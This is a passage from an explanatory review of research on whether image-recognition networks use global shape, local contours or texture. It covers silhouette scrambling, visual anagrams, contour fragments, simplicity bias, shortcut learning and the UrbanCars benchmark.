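Baker and colleagues then removed most of the competing cues. VGG-19 and AlexNet, an older CNN, failed on glass figurines and outline drawings but named some plain black silhouettes correctly. An outline and a silhouette can have the same shape, so a network that used overall shape should have recognized both. Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks were using short stretches of edge.

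One test used silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and altered them in two ways. Scrambling the parts destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. The other alteration made small changes along the contour but left the overall shape intact. People still recognized these objects easily, but the networks no longer classified them correctly.

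The two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone, because they rule out the explanation that one kind of picture was harder. Baker and colleagues conclude that networks have no access to global shape, which is more than the experiment shows, because a network could have some information about the whole object and still classify it by its local edges. The choice of silhouettes may also have favoured the conclusion. A network that names a silhouette correctly by its local edges will still do so after scrambling, and the selection would have left out any silhouettes whose local edges were uninformative.

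### Animals put together wrongly

In 2022, Nicholas Baker, of Loyola University Chicago, and James Elder, of York University in Toronto, published a version of the scrambling test in the journal *iScience*. They cut animal silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves, so that a bear's front legs might end up under its rump. The result was less jumbled than a set of scattered parts, because it was still one black shape with most of its local contour unchanged. The rearrangement made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks. In York University's press release, *Study* (2022), Elder said that networks do not see objects by their configural shape, as people do, and that this could be dangerous in practical uses.

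Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the flip leaves a symmetrical shape unchanged, and that plain black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

Both scrambling tests are also limited by their answer choices. A bear with its legs on backwards has no correct label, and "bear" may still be the best choice on the list. A network that detected the odd arrangement could reasonably give the same answer as one that did not. A better test would give each arrangement its own correct label.

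### Two animals from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues did this with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces in different orders. In one order the pieces show a wolf, and in the other an elephant. A diffusion model can make such a pair if it works on both pictures at once:

1. Start with random noise, divided into a four-by-four grid, and choose a second order for the squares.
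2. Have the model estimate which noise to remove so that the picture looks more like a wolf.
3. Put the squares into the second order and have the model estimate which noise to remove so that the picture looks more like an elephant.
4. Move the second estimate back into the original order, add it to the first, and remove some of the combined noise.
5. Repeat until the noise is gone.

In symbols, the combined estimate at each step is

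ε = ε(wolf) + *P*⁻¹[ε(elephant)]

where *P* is the rearrangement of the squares and *P*⁻¹ undoes it. Each step pulls every square towards something that can serve as part of both animals. A curve in one square might be the wolf's back in one picture and the elephant's trunk in the other. The descriptions all asked for a painting in simple black paint on a grey background, which keeps colour and scenery from giving the animal away.

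The set has 72 pairs and nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The measure, called the Configural Shape Score, counts a pair only if the model names both of its pictures correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both pictures right ÷ all pairs

A model that only adds up evidence from the separate squares gets the same evidence from both pictures in a pair, so it gives the same answer for both. It could be right about the wolf every time, and so on half of all the pictures, but it would score 0% because it would never get a whole pair right. A model that guesses at random among the nine animals gets a pair right with probability 1/9 × 1/9, or 1 in 81, which is less than one pair in the whole set on average. Merely ignoring texture can raise a model's shape bias but not this score, which is the score's main advantage over shape bias.

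(The squares that reach a model are not quite identical. Doshi and colleagues trimmed each picture from 256 pixels across to 224, so a square on the border loses a strip that it keeps in the middle. The strip is 16 pixels wide and mostly background, so it probably matters little.)

They tested 86 trained models. The table shows some of them, with the number of pairs worked out from the scores.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs right, of 72 | Configural Shape Score |
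|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4% | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1% | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 4 | 5.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 56 | 77.8% |

The most informative comparison is between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP, two vision transformers of the same size with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. ViT-B/16, which learned from labelled pictures, scored 23.61%, while SigLIP, which learned by matching pictures with text, scored 77.78%. DINOv2, also a vision transformer, learned from pictures alone. Models trained like SigLIP or DINOv2 took the top places, and according to Doshi and colleagues the best came close to the human score.

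If a model's errors on the two pictures of a pair were unrelated, its pairwise score would be the square of its accuracy on single pictures. A score of 23.61% would then mean about 49% accuracy on single pictures, which a model could also reach without using the arrangement. A score of 77.78% would mean about 88%. The pairwise score therefore shows a larger gap between such models than single-picture accuracy would.

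The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning to match pictures with text, because SigLIP and the supervised ViT also differed in their training pictures and in how they answered. SigLIP compared each picture with the names of the nine animals, while the supervised ViT chose among ImageNet's labels, which the researchers then grouped into the nine categories. The answering method can't explain the whole gap, because a large version of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with text, answered through ImageNet's labels and also scored 77.78%.

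Doshi and colleagues tested three training methods that raise shape bias and found that they barely changed the Configural Shape Score. The methods were training on painting-style images such as Stylized-ImageNet, training on images with tiny changes designed to fool the model, and passing only the strongest responses in each layer to the next. Across all 86 models, shape bias and the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

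### How the high-scoring models use the arrangement

In a vision transformer, image patches exchange information through a step called attention. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2, one layer at a time, so that each patch could draw either only on patches within one or two steps of it or only on patches farther away. The part of the model that summarises the image for the final answer could still draw on everything.

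Blocking attention between distant patches sharply lowered DINOv2's Configural Shape Score, especially when done in the middle layers, while blocking it between nearby patches had almost no effect. The supervised ViT depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of a high-scoring model use distant parts of an image to reinterpret each local part.

However, restricting the model to near patches removes about 95% of the connections, while restricting it to distant ones removes about 5%. DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them, counting the patch itself, lie within two steps of any given patch. Some of the damage may therefore come from how much information the model lost, rather than how far away it was. Letting each patch draw on 13 others chosen at random would separate the two explanations. The milder effect on the supervised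 ViT is some evidence that distance matters, but that model got only 17 pairs right before the restrictions, so its score had little room to fall.

Doshi and colleagues' second analysis also works for CNNs because it does not depend on attention. It compared the internal activity for three kinds of picture pairs, 60 of each: different animals made from the same pieces, different animals made from different pieces, and the same animal made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar activity. Past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal began to produce similar activity, and by the end shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.67%, shared pieces mattered most in every layer.

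In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) tracked information about position and content separately through the layers. In models with a high Configural Shape Score, information about where each patch lies stays intact deep into the network, while information about what it shows picks up more and more context from elsewhere in the image. When the researchers removed that context in the middle layers, the score collapsed.

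A model might pass the anagram test without using an object's overall shape. Rearranging the squares creates new junctions where they meet, and a model might recognise the elephant from a few distinctive junctions alone. BagNets are a good check on this, because their small patches can straddle a junction but cannot relate distant parts of a picture. They got between one and four pairs right, so details at the junctions are not enough by themselves. But the largest BagNet patches are 33 pixels wide, and the squares are 64 pixels wide. A model that combined two or three neighbouring squares could recognise a head, for example, without using the whole outline. A high score therefore shows that a model uses relations between parts over a fair distance, but possibly not over the whole object.

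Models with a high Configural Shape Score also tended to do well on four other tests, and the score predicted those results better than shape bias did:

| Other test | Correlation with Configural Shape Score | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy pictures | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Use of the object over its background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Use of where patterns lie in the picture (phase) | 0.73 | 0.52 |
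| Range of detail needed for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

These correlations don't show that using the arrangement makes a model robust to noise. Models with better training may do well on everything, and many of the 86 models are closely related, so they provide less evidence than 86 independent models would. Doshi and colleagues also note that the anagrams contain only arrangements the diffusion model could draw.

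### Silhouettes again, with over 200 networks

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much broader comparison in *iScience*, with less favourable results for the models. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, they compared people with more than 200 networks with varied designs and training. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, without a recognisable outline. Others were filled with many small objects side by side, which kept the objects' inner details but removed the usual outline.

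People did better than every network whenever only the silhouette remained, and no network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The German magazine Spektrum reports that models sometimes labelled the altered pictures as crossword puzzles. "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so a network limited to those labels can assign it to a black-and-white pattern it does not recognise.

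The study shows people and networks one cue at a time, which avoids the main difficulty of conflict tests. It also covers far more kinds of object than the nine animals in the anagrams. But the networks may have failed on silhouettes partly because training photographs rarely contain them, whereas people have seen silhouettes on road signs and in picture books.

### Outlines broken into fragments

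Even a silhouette keeps every local contour. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) removed most of these too. They traced the contours of 48 objects in 12 categories, including bananas and shovels, and replaced each line with either short, separate segments that followed the contour or dots with no direction. Individual dots look the same in every object, so a model can recognise a dotted banana only from the dots' positions. The study used nine levels of fragment density, from 12% to 100% of the maximum number that would fit without overlapping.

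Fifty people took part, half assigned to segments and half to dots. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.33% of the time. They began with the fewest fragments and finished with complete contours and colour photographs. Because they might learn the objects along the way, ten other people took part in a control experiment.

Lonnqvist and colleagues gave the networks two chances. Those with ImageNet labels answered in the usual way, and the researchers converted the labels to the 12 categories. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activity, using 120 other fragmented pictures. For each group, they fitted a line of the form

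accuracy = *a* × ln(*x*) + *b*

where *x* is the percentage of fragments. For people, *a* was 0.29 and *b* was −0.51. The table gives the average accuracies that the fitted lines imply.

| | 12% of fragments | 35% of fragments | 100% of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks, usual labels | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| Networks, new classifier | 25% | 35% | 44% |

Giving the networks a new classifier roughly tripled their accuracy, so much of their failure came from how they turned features into labels. With the fewest fragments, the networks with the new classifier did about as well as people. But doubling the number of fragments raised people's accuracy by about 20 points, while the networks gained 6 points with the new classifier and 3 with their usual labels.

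People did much better with line segments than with dots, which suggests that they join fragments into a continuous contour (contour integration). On average, the networks also did better with segments. Training set size was the best predictor of a network's accuracy (a correlation of 0.81), and the network's design mattered little. The researchers had trained about half of the 1,038 networks in this analysis themselves, some on only a few hundred pictures, and such a wide range of training set sizes makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Networks began to approach human accuracy only when they had trained on about five billion images.

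Doshi (2025, *PLOS Computational Biology*) found that standard CNNs trained to recognise objects do not integrate contours as people do, but that further training can teach them to. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained networks for contour integration and found that they developed a stronger shape bias than networks trained specifically to favour shape. However, training that raised shape bias did little to improve the Configural Shape Score. A strong shape bias may therefore be a poor sign that a network has learned to use contours, even if learning to use them increases shape bias.

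*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the experiment, reports that all the networks were far below people on the fragmented images. The 2025 paper reported one model near the human level, the 2024 vision-language model GPT-4o, but this does not contradict the summary because GPT-4o was not one of the 1,038 networks. The summary is blunter about the largest networks, which the 2025 paper describes as starting to approach people.

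Herzog and colleagues also point out that the networks recognised the colour photographs perfectly, so a network can evidently become very good at recognising objects without integrating contours well. They ask whether people, too, might use separate processes for following contours and recognising objects.

### Why the best models can approach people while every model falls short

Some models did well on the anagrams, but none of the more than 200 networks tested by Kato, He and colleagues matched people on silhouettes. Part of this difference comes from how the results are summarized. The anagram summary describes the best models, although most did badly. The silhouette summary would be true whether the gap between networks and people was narrow or wide. If people scored 80% on a test and the best model scored 75%, it would be correct to say either that the model approached human performance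 or that it fell short.

The pictures also test different abilities. An anagram piece contains painted fur and perhaps an eye or an ear, so a model can use familiar parts and their arrangement. A silhouette shows only the contour, and a dotted outline shows only dots along it. SigLIP could use the position of an elephant's trunk to recognise the animal in an anagram and still fail to recognise it from a dotted outline. The anagram results therefore support the claim that some models use the arrangement of parts, but not the broader claim that they recognise shape as flexibly as people do.

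The standard of success also differs. To do well on the anagrams, a model has to tell nine animals apart. To match people in the 2026 *iScience* study, it would need the same strengths and weaknesses as people across silhouettes, textures and crowded pictures of 48 kinds of object. A model that beat people at naming textures would fail that standard even if it equalled them on silhouettes.

The studies used different models, objects and lists of answers, and none shows how much each difference affected the results. Researchers could find out by showing the same nine animals as anagrams, silhouettes and fragmented outlines to the same people and models. If SigLIP and DINOv2 kept their lead over the supervised ViT in all three, the Configural Shape Score would be measuring a general ability to use overall shape. If they kept it only on the anagrams, the score would be measuring something narrower,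 such as sensitivity to how painted parts of animals fit together.

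## Why a network learns one cue and neglects another

Most of the networks in the last three sections learned from photographs, where nobody knows exactly how well each cue predicts the label. To find out why a network prefers one cue, researchers train it on data where they set how predictive each cue is. They have studied three possible causes, which could all contribute: the network's architecture, its training data (including how developers crop and recolour the pictures), and how easily a network can extract each cue.

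### Colour, shape and texture on equal terms

For *What shapes feature representations?*, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen made 100,000 pictures of simple objects. Each object has one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, and every combination appears in 100 versions. In some training sets, two cues always went together, so that, for example, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. A network could then get the label right from shape, colour or both. Hermann and Lampinen measured how accurately a simple classifier could recover each cue from the trained network's internal activity.

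When colour was paired with shape, AlexNet and ResNet-50 both kept mainly colour, and when shape was paired with texture, they kept mainly shape. At some layers, training even made the neglected cue harder to recover, so training had removed useful information.

The order of the three cues was the same before any training. An untrained network has random filters, but they still respond differently to different pictures. A classifier could recover colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In another set of images, each showing a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter, it could recover either letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that examining an untrained network is a way to predict which cues it might use that takes little computation.

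They also trained networks on one cue that always gave the right label and another that matched it only some of the time. After training, the second cue was usually no easier to recover than before, and often harder, almost regardless of how often it matched the label. It became slightly easier to recover only when it matched 90% of the time.

These results are a reason to doubt that the architecture of CNNs makes them favour texture. CNNs trained on ImageNet tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape, but texture ranked last here and in DiagViB-6. However, the textures in these pictures were fine patterns and the shapes were simple, so the order might differ for fur and the outlines of dogs.

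### Cropping, blur and colour changes

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, labeled by either shape or texture. The fairest comparison used images of large letters made of small ones, because the two cues differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter than the small ones.

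Hermann and colleagues then changed how ImageNet photographs were cropped during training. Developers usually train a network on a random piece of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area and resized to a standard size. Such a piece may contain plenty of fur but only part of the animal's outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue. Training on the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. Both networks lost about six points of accuracy on ImageNet.

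Colour distortion, blur and noise also raised shape bias, and their effects were cumulative. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it. The two middle columns give the shares of cue-conflict images that ResNet-50 classified by shape and by texture.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape named | Texture named | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
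| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network named the shape more than three times as often at the end, so the higher score did not come only from fewer texture answers. Its accuracy on sketches also rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points, which suggests that texture helps predict ImageNet's labels.

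A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. The alterations probably caused this difference, rather than the training goal, because the network trained on labels reached 40.4% when Hermann and colleagues gave it the same altered pictures. Architecture had a small effect too. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention between nearby positions left its shape bias about the same, at 20.2% compared with 23.2%. Some later vision transformers had a much higher shape bias, but many of them were also trained on far more data.

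The networks that relied on texture still encoded shape. Using the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers, a simple classifier could identify the shape of a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. Near the end of ResNet-50, it could identify shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9%. Guessing would give 6.25% in each case. Shape became harder to recover in the layers after that, so part of the preference for texture arose late, as the networks turned features into labels.

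Hermann and colleagues conclude that the difference between people and CNNs may come mainly from the data they see. Their results support this for the CNNs they tested, but don't show how the data cause the difference. Small crops make shape a worse predictor of the label. Blur and noise make fine texture harder to extract and may also make it a worse predictor. To separate these effects, researchers have to control how well a cue predicts the label independently of how easily a network can extract it.

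### Simplicity bias

Hermann and Lampinen did this with lists of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. The first half of each list contained an easy cue, which a single layer could extract. The second half contained a hard cue, which depended on whether two of the numbers differed. A single layer can't compute that by adding up weighted inputs. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the easy cue's match rate varied.

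A small five-layer network could learn the hard cue, since it relied on that cue when the easy one was unreliable. Once the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network relied on the easy cue instead, even though the hard cue was still right more often.

This is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Many researchers thought this bias helped networks do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make a network ignore better cues. The paper measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between two classes needs. One piece is enough if cars have high values on the cue and trucks have low ones, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands along the scale.

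Shah and colleagues made images that stack a handwritten digit on a small photograph. One class has a 0 above a car and the other has a 1 above a truck. Four standard CNNs, including ResNet-50, learned to classify these images perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the photographs instead did not change the networks' accuracy.

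The networks ignored the vehicles and relied on the digits, which were the better cue. A CNN trained on the photographs alone scored 95.4%, while the digits allowed a perfect score, so using both could not have raised accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

Shah and colleagues found stronger evidence in data without images. Each example had one simple cue that could predict the label 95% of the time and 49 complex cues, each with seven alternating bands, that could predict it perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 94% to 95% on new examples, and 50% when the simple cue was random. The same networks scored 100% when the simple cue was absent from the data, so they could learn the complex cues. They scored between 98% and 100% in training, so they had memorised most of the exceptions to the simple cue without learning a rule that covered them.

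They also proved that training a network with one hidden layer can give a simple cue much more weight than a three-band cue, even when both predict the label perfectly. Neither averaging the answers of several networks nor training on inputs with small changes designed to fool the network restored the use of the complex cues.

More training may not help either. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), networks trained on stacked digits and photographs still relied mainly on the digits late in training. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have demonstrated the bias on partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. A digit and a photograph in separate halves of a picture are easier to separate than a cat's outline and its fur.

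One possible explanation for simplicity bias is that the simple cue soon removes most of the errors, leaving little reason for the network to learn another. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, made both cues necessary by training networks to report each one through a separate output. In their first experiment, the easy cue was the value of one input and the hard cue was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. A four-layer network learned to report both perfectly on new examples. They then measured how much of the network's internal activity each cue accounted for:

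share explained = 1 − (variation left after predicting the activity from the cue ÷ total variation)

Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy cue explained far more of the network's activity than the hard one. Training the network on the hard cue first narrowed this gap, and the gap closed when they also counted every pattern of the four inputs that determine the hard cue. The difference therefore comes partly from learning the easy cue earlier and partly from the many ways a network can encode a hard one. They found similar results in image and language tasks, though some combinations of architecture, training method and task weakened or reversed them. A network may therefore still use a cue that explains little of its activity.

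### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, defined two properties of a cue that earlier studies had often mixed together. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. They called the more available but less predictive cue the shortcut, and the other the core cue.

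Their data start from two numbers per example, one for each cue. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A rule that goes only by the sign of the number is right with probability

ρ = Φ(μ)

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. A cue with μ = 1.28 is right 90% of the time, and one with μ = 0.84 is right 80% of the time. To make a cue more available, they multiply its number by a factor α before it reaches the network. This enlarges the signal without making it more informative. They can also make a cue less available by passing it through random layers that the network has to learn to undo.

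In the image version, each picture is 224 pixels across and contains a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. The circle is the shortcut and the square is the core cue. Each shape's colour depends on its number, and its area sets its availability. The basic area is 400 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, and the circle can be up to five times larger.

When a circle and a square each predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. With a circle four times the size of the square, it was biased towards the circle even when the circle predicted the label less accurately than the square did.

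To measure this bias, Hermann and colleagues had to allow for the fact that the best possible rule may also use the circle to some extent. They tested the network on an even grid of combinations of the two numbers. On such a grid, their measure amounts to

reliance = |2*A*(circle) − 1| − |2*A*(square) − 1|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best rule

where *A* is the share of answers that agree with the sign of that shape's number. A network that uses only the circle has a reliance of 1, and one that uses only the square has a reliance of −1. Suppose a network agrees with the circle on 80% of the grid and with the square on 70%. Its reliance is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If the best rule agrees with the circle on 70% and with the square on 80%, its reliance is −0.2, and the network's shortcut bias is 0.4. A positive bias means that the network uses the circle more than it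 should, but it may still use the square more than the circle.

They also worked out mathematically how the two properties trade off in very wide two-layer networks. A linear network, which only multiplies and adds, has no bias towards the more available cue. Most networks also apply a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. With that step, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger α × μ.

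Suppose the square is right 90% of the time and has α = 1, so its product is 1.28. If the circle is right 80% of the time and has α = 1.4, its product is 1.4 × 0.84, or 1.18, and the network is more sensitive to the square. If the circle has α = 2 instead, its product is 1.68, and the network is more sensitive to the circle even though the square is right more often. The table gives the value of the circle's α at which the two products are equal.

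| Circle right | μ | α needed to match the square |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.1 |

These thresholds come from a simplified calculation that assumes the examples of each class lie close together. The calculation gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The values of α also do not correspond directly to the area of a circle in a picture, because a CNN processes pictures differently.

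Experiments with small networks on non-image data agreed with the theory that nonlinear steps increase the bias, and showed that the bias grew with depth. Architecture is therefore part of the cause. But nearly every modern image model is deep and nonlinear, so those properties can't explain why one model follows texture and another shape.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effects when they edited the Waterbirds photographs. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 lost more accuracy on mismatched pictures than the best statistical rule would have. The network relied more on the bird when they enlarged the bird, or when they removed patches of the background, blurred it, added noise to it or took out its colour. Enlarging the bird made the bird more available and the background less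 available, while the other changes affected only the background.

These networks learned from at most about 1,200 pictures. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet showed similar effects when only its last layer was trained on the new task. Availability could also help explain why CNNs so often classified the 2018 cue-conflict images by texture, which covered the whole picture.

### People trained on the same images

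If networks rely on cues according to how predictive and available they are, people given the same images might rely on the same cues. *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2020) found that a CNN may classify pictures by a single pixel that predicts the category. For *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) then taught people and CNNs the same new categories of artificial objects.

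Each object consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments, and learners had to sort the objects into five categories. One cue was the object's shape, meaning the arrangement of its segments. The other differed between experiments:

- a patch of a certain colour at a certain place
- the colour of one segment
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole object

In the test images shown after training, the two cues either agreed or conflicted, or only one was present. Twenty-five people took part in each experiment.

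When shape and a second cue both always gave the right category, people learned the shape and ignored the second cue, whether it was the patch, the segment colour or the patch size. Tested on the second cue alone, they scored 20% to 24%, where guessing would give 20%. Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from a fifth of the training images, which made the second cue more predictive than shape. People still relied on shape and scored 18% to 24% on the second cue.

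A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet preferred the other cue from the start, and relied on it almost exclusively once it was more predictive. Neither learned both cues, which an ideal statistical learner would have done.

The colour of the whole object was the exception. When shape and colour were equally predictive, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour, but when colour was more predictive, only 7 relied on shape. People can therefore shift towards a more predictive cue, at least if it is as easy to see as the colour of a whole object.

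In a further experiment, the objects had no consistent shape, so people had only the other cue to learn. They scored 99% with overall colour, 52% with patch size, 21% with segment colour and 17% with the patch. The ResNet-50 learned all four. Telling new participants which cue to look for, and showing each image for three seconds instead of one, did not improve scores for the patch or the segment colour. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that working memory limits people, because they must track several colours or places and the category that goes with each. People's choice of shape in the earlier experiments may therefore partly reflect what they were able to learn.

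The study also tested whether training data could give a CNN a lasting preference for shape. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet used shape more than the standard one, but it favoured the other cue when that cue was more predictive, even when only its last layer could learn. Data that give a network a high shape bias on one task therefore don't make it rely on shape in the next, whereas people look for shape in new tasks too.

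The comparison is limited because people had a lifetime of experience in which shape was useful, which no amount of ImageNet training can match. It is also limited because the shape in these images was an arrangement of segments, which standard CNNs use poorly even in the visual anagrams. Networks might have made more use of a cue based on the outlines of parts.

### Cues that are reliable early in training

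The images a network trains on first may also affect which cues it uses later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over small photographs in ten classes. During early training, the texture matched the object's class with probability *p*. The networks then trained on pictures in which the texture was a highly reliable cue.

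The table gives results on pictures whose object and texture disagreed, averaged over a small CNN and a ResNet-18. The first figure in each cell is how often the networks' output matched the object, and the second is how often it matched the texture. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Early training | Before further training | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.10 | 31% / 7% | 5% / 83% | 0% / 100% |
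| *p* = 0.50 | 15% / 56% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 100% |
| *p* = 0.75 | 9% / 75% | 0% / 99% | 0% / 100% |
| *p* = 1 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| *p* = 1, degraded pictures | 0% / 98% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

At *p* = 0.10, the texture carried no information about the class, and the networks rarely relied on it. One epoch of training with a reliable texture removed most of this tendency to ignore it. The effect lasted longer in an experiment with textured digits. After one such epoch, a very small CNN still named the digit in 63% of pictures where digit and texture conflicted if *p* had been 0.25 in earlier training, compared with 13% if *p* had been 0.75. A small attention-based network also relied less on the texture after early training with *p* = 0.25 than with *p* = 1.

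Park and colleagues also tested larger models, such as DINOv2, but trained only a simple classifier on their fixed features. Accuracy on conflicting photographs, averaged over seven sets of features (one of them the raw pixels), fell from 57% at *p* = 0.10 to 11% at *p* = 1. Features from large models can therefore support either rule, depending on the data used to train the classifier. Only the experiments on smaller networks provide evidence that early training itself matters.

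Degrading the pictures in Park and colleagues' tests did not help as long as the texture still predicted the class perfectly, because the networks could still follow the texture easily enough. Lu and colleagues did raise a ResNet-50's shape bias, using pictures that imitated the development of human eyesight. The low contrast of their early pictures did most to raise it, and this low contrast made texture less available to the network.

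The later training also differed. Lu and colleagues next trained their networks on clear photographs, in which texture is useful but far from a perfect guide, and the networks kept their preference for shape. Their work is the better evidence that early experience can have a lasting effect on a full-sized network trained on many photographs. Malhotra and colleagues found that a shape-biased ResNet-50 switched to whichever cue best predicted the new categories, so a preference for shape may not last if texture later becomes a much better guide.

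## Realistic images with one factor changed

Circles, digits and coloured patches give researchers full control, but networks may use cues differently in photographs. Researchers can keep much of that control in more realistic pictures by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them elsewhere, rendering three-dimensional models, or generating pictures with a diffusion model. All of these methods can change more than the factor under study, so a network may fail because of a pasted edge or an odd-looking surface.

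### Cars with two misleading cues

Waterbirds has one false cue, the background. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a set with two false cues, the background and a second object. Each image shows a car in the centre, the other object to its right and a background, all taken from photographs. The network has to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. Urban cars go with backgrounds such as alleys and objects such as stop signs, while country cars go with forest roads and cows.

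In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither does in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of every combination. All the pictures contain pasted objects, so pasting alone can't explain a difference between combinations.

A ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on pictures with the same mix as in training. Li and colleagues report how far accuracy fell below that figure when one or both cues were misleading. The table converts these drops to accuracies and includes results for some methods meant to prevent shortcuts.

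| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| Reweighting by background | 92% | 69% | 40% |
| Reweighting by object | 64% | 95% | 41% |
| Reweighting by both | 81% | 88% | 75% |
| CutMix | 52% | 92% | 10% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The reweighting method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds gives more weight in training to groups of pictures with high error, so it needs labels for the misleading cue. When only the background was labeled, the network got better at handling misleading backgrounds but worse at handling misleading objects, and labeling only the object had the reverse effect. Li and colleagues named this pattern after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever one is hit. CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one training picture into another,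 had a similar effect without using cue labels.

Some methods try to identify a shortcut from what a network learns first. After one epoch, the network's answers matched the background in 83% of validation pictures and the object in 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A method called EIIL uses such a partly trained network. With the network from after one epoch, EIIL reduced the accuracy drop from misleading backgrounds from 15 points to 4, but increased the drop from misleading objects from 11 points to 25. With the network from after two epochs, the drops were 22 points for backgrounds and 7 for objects.

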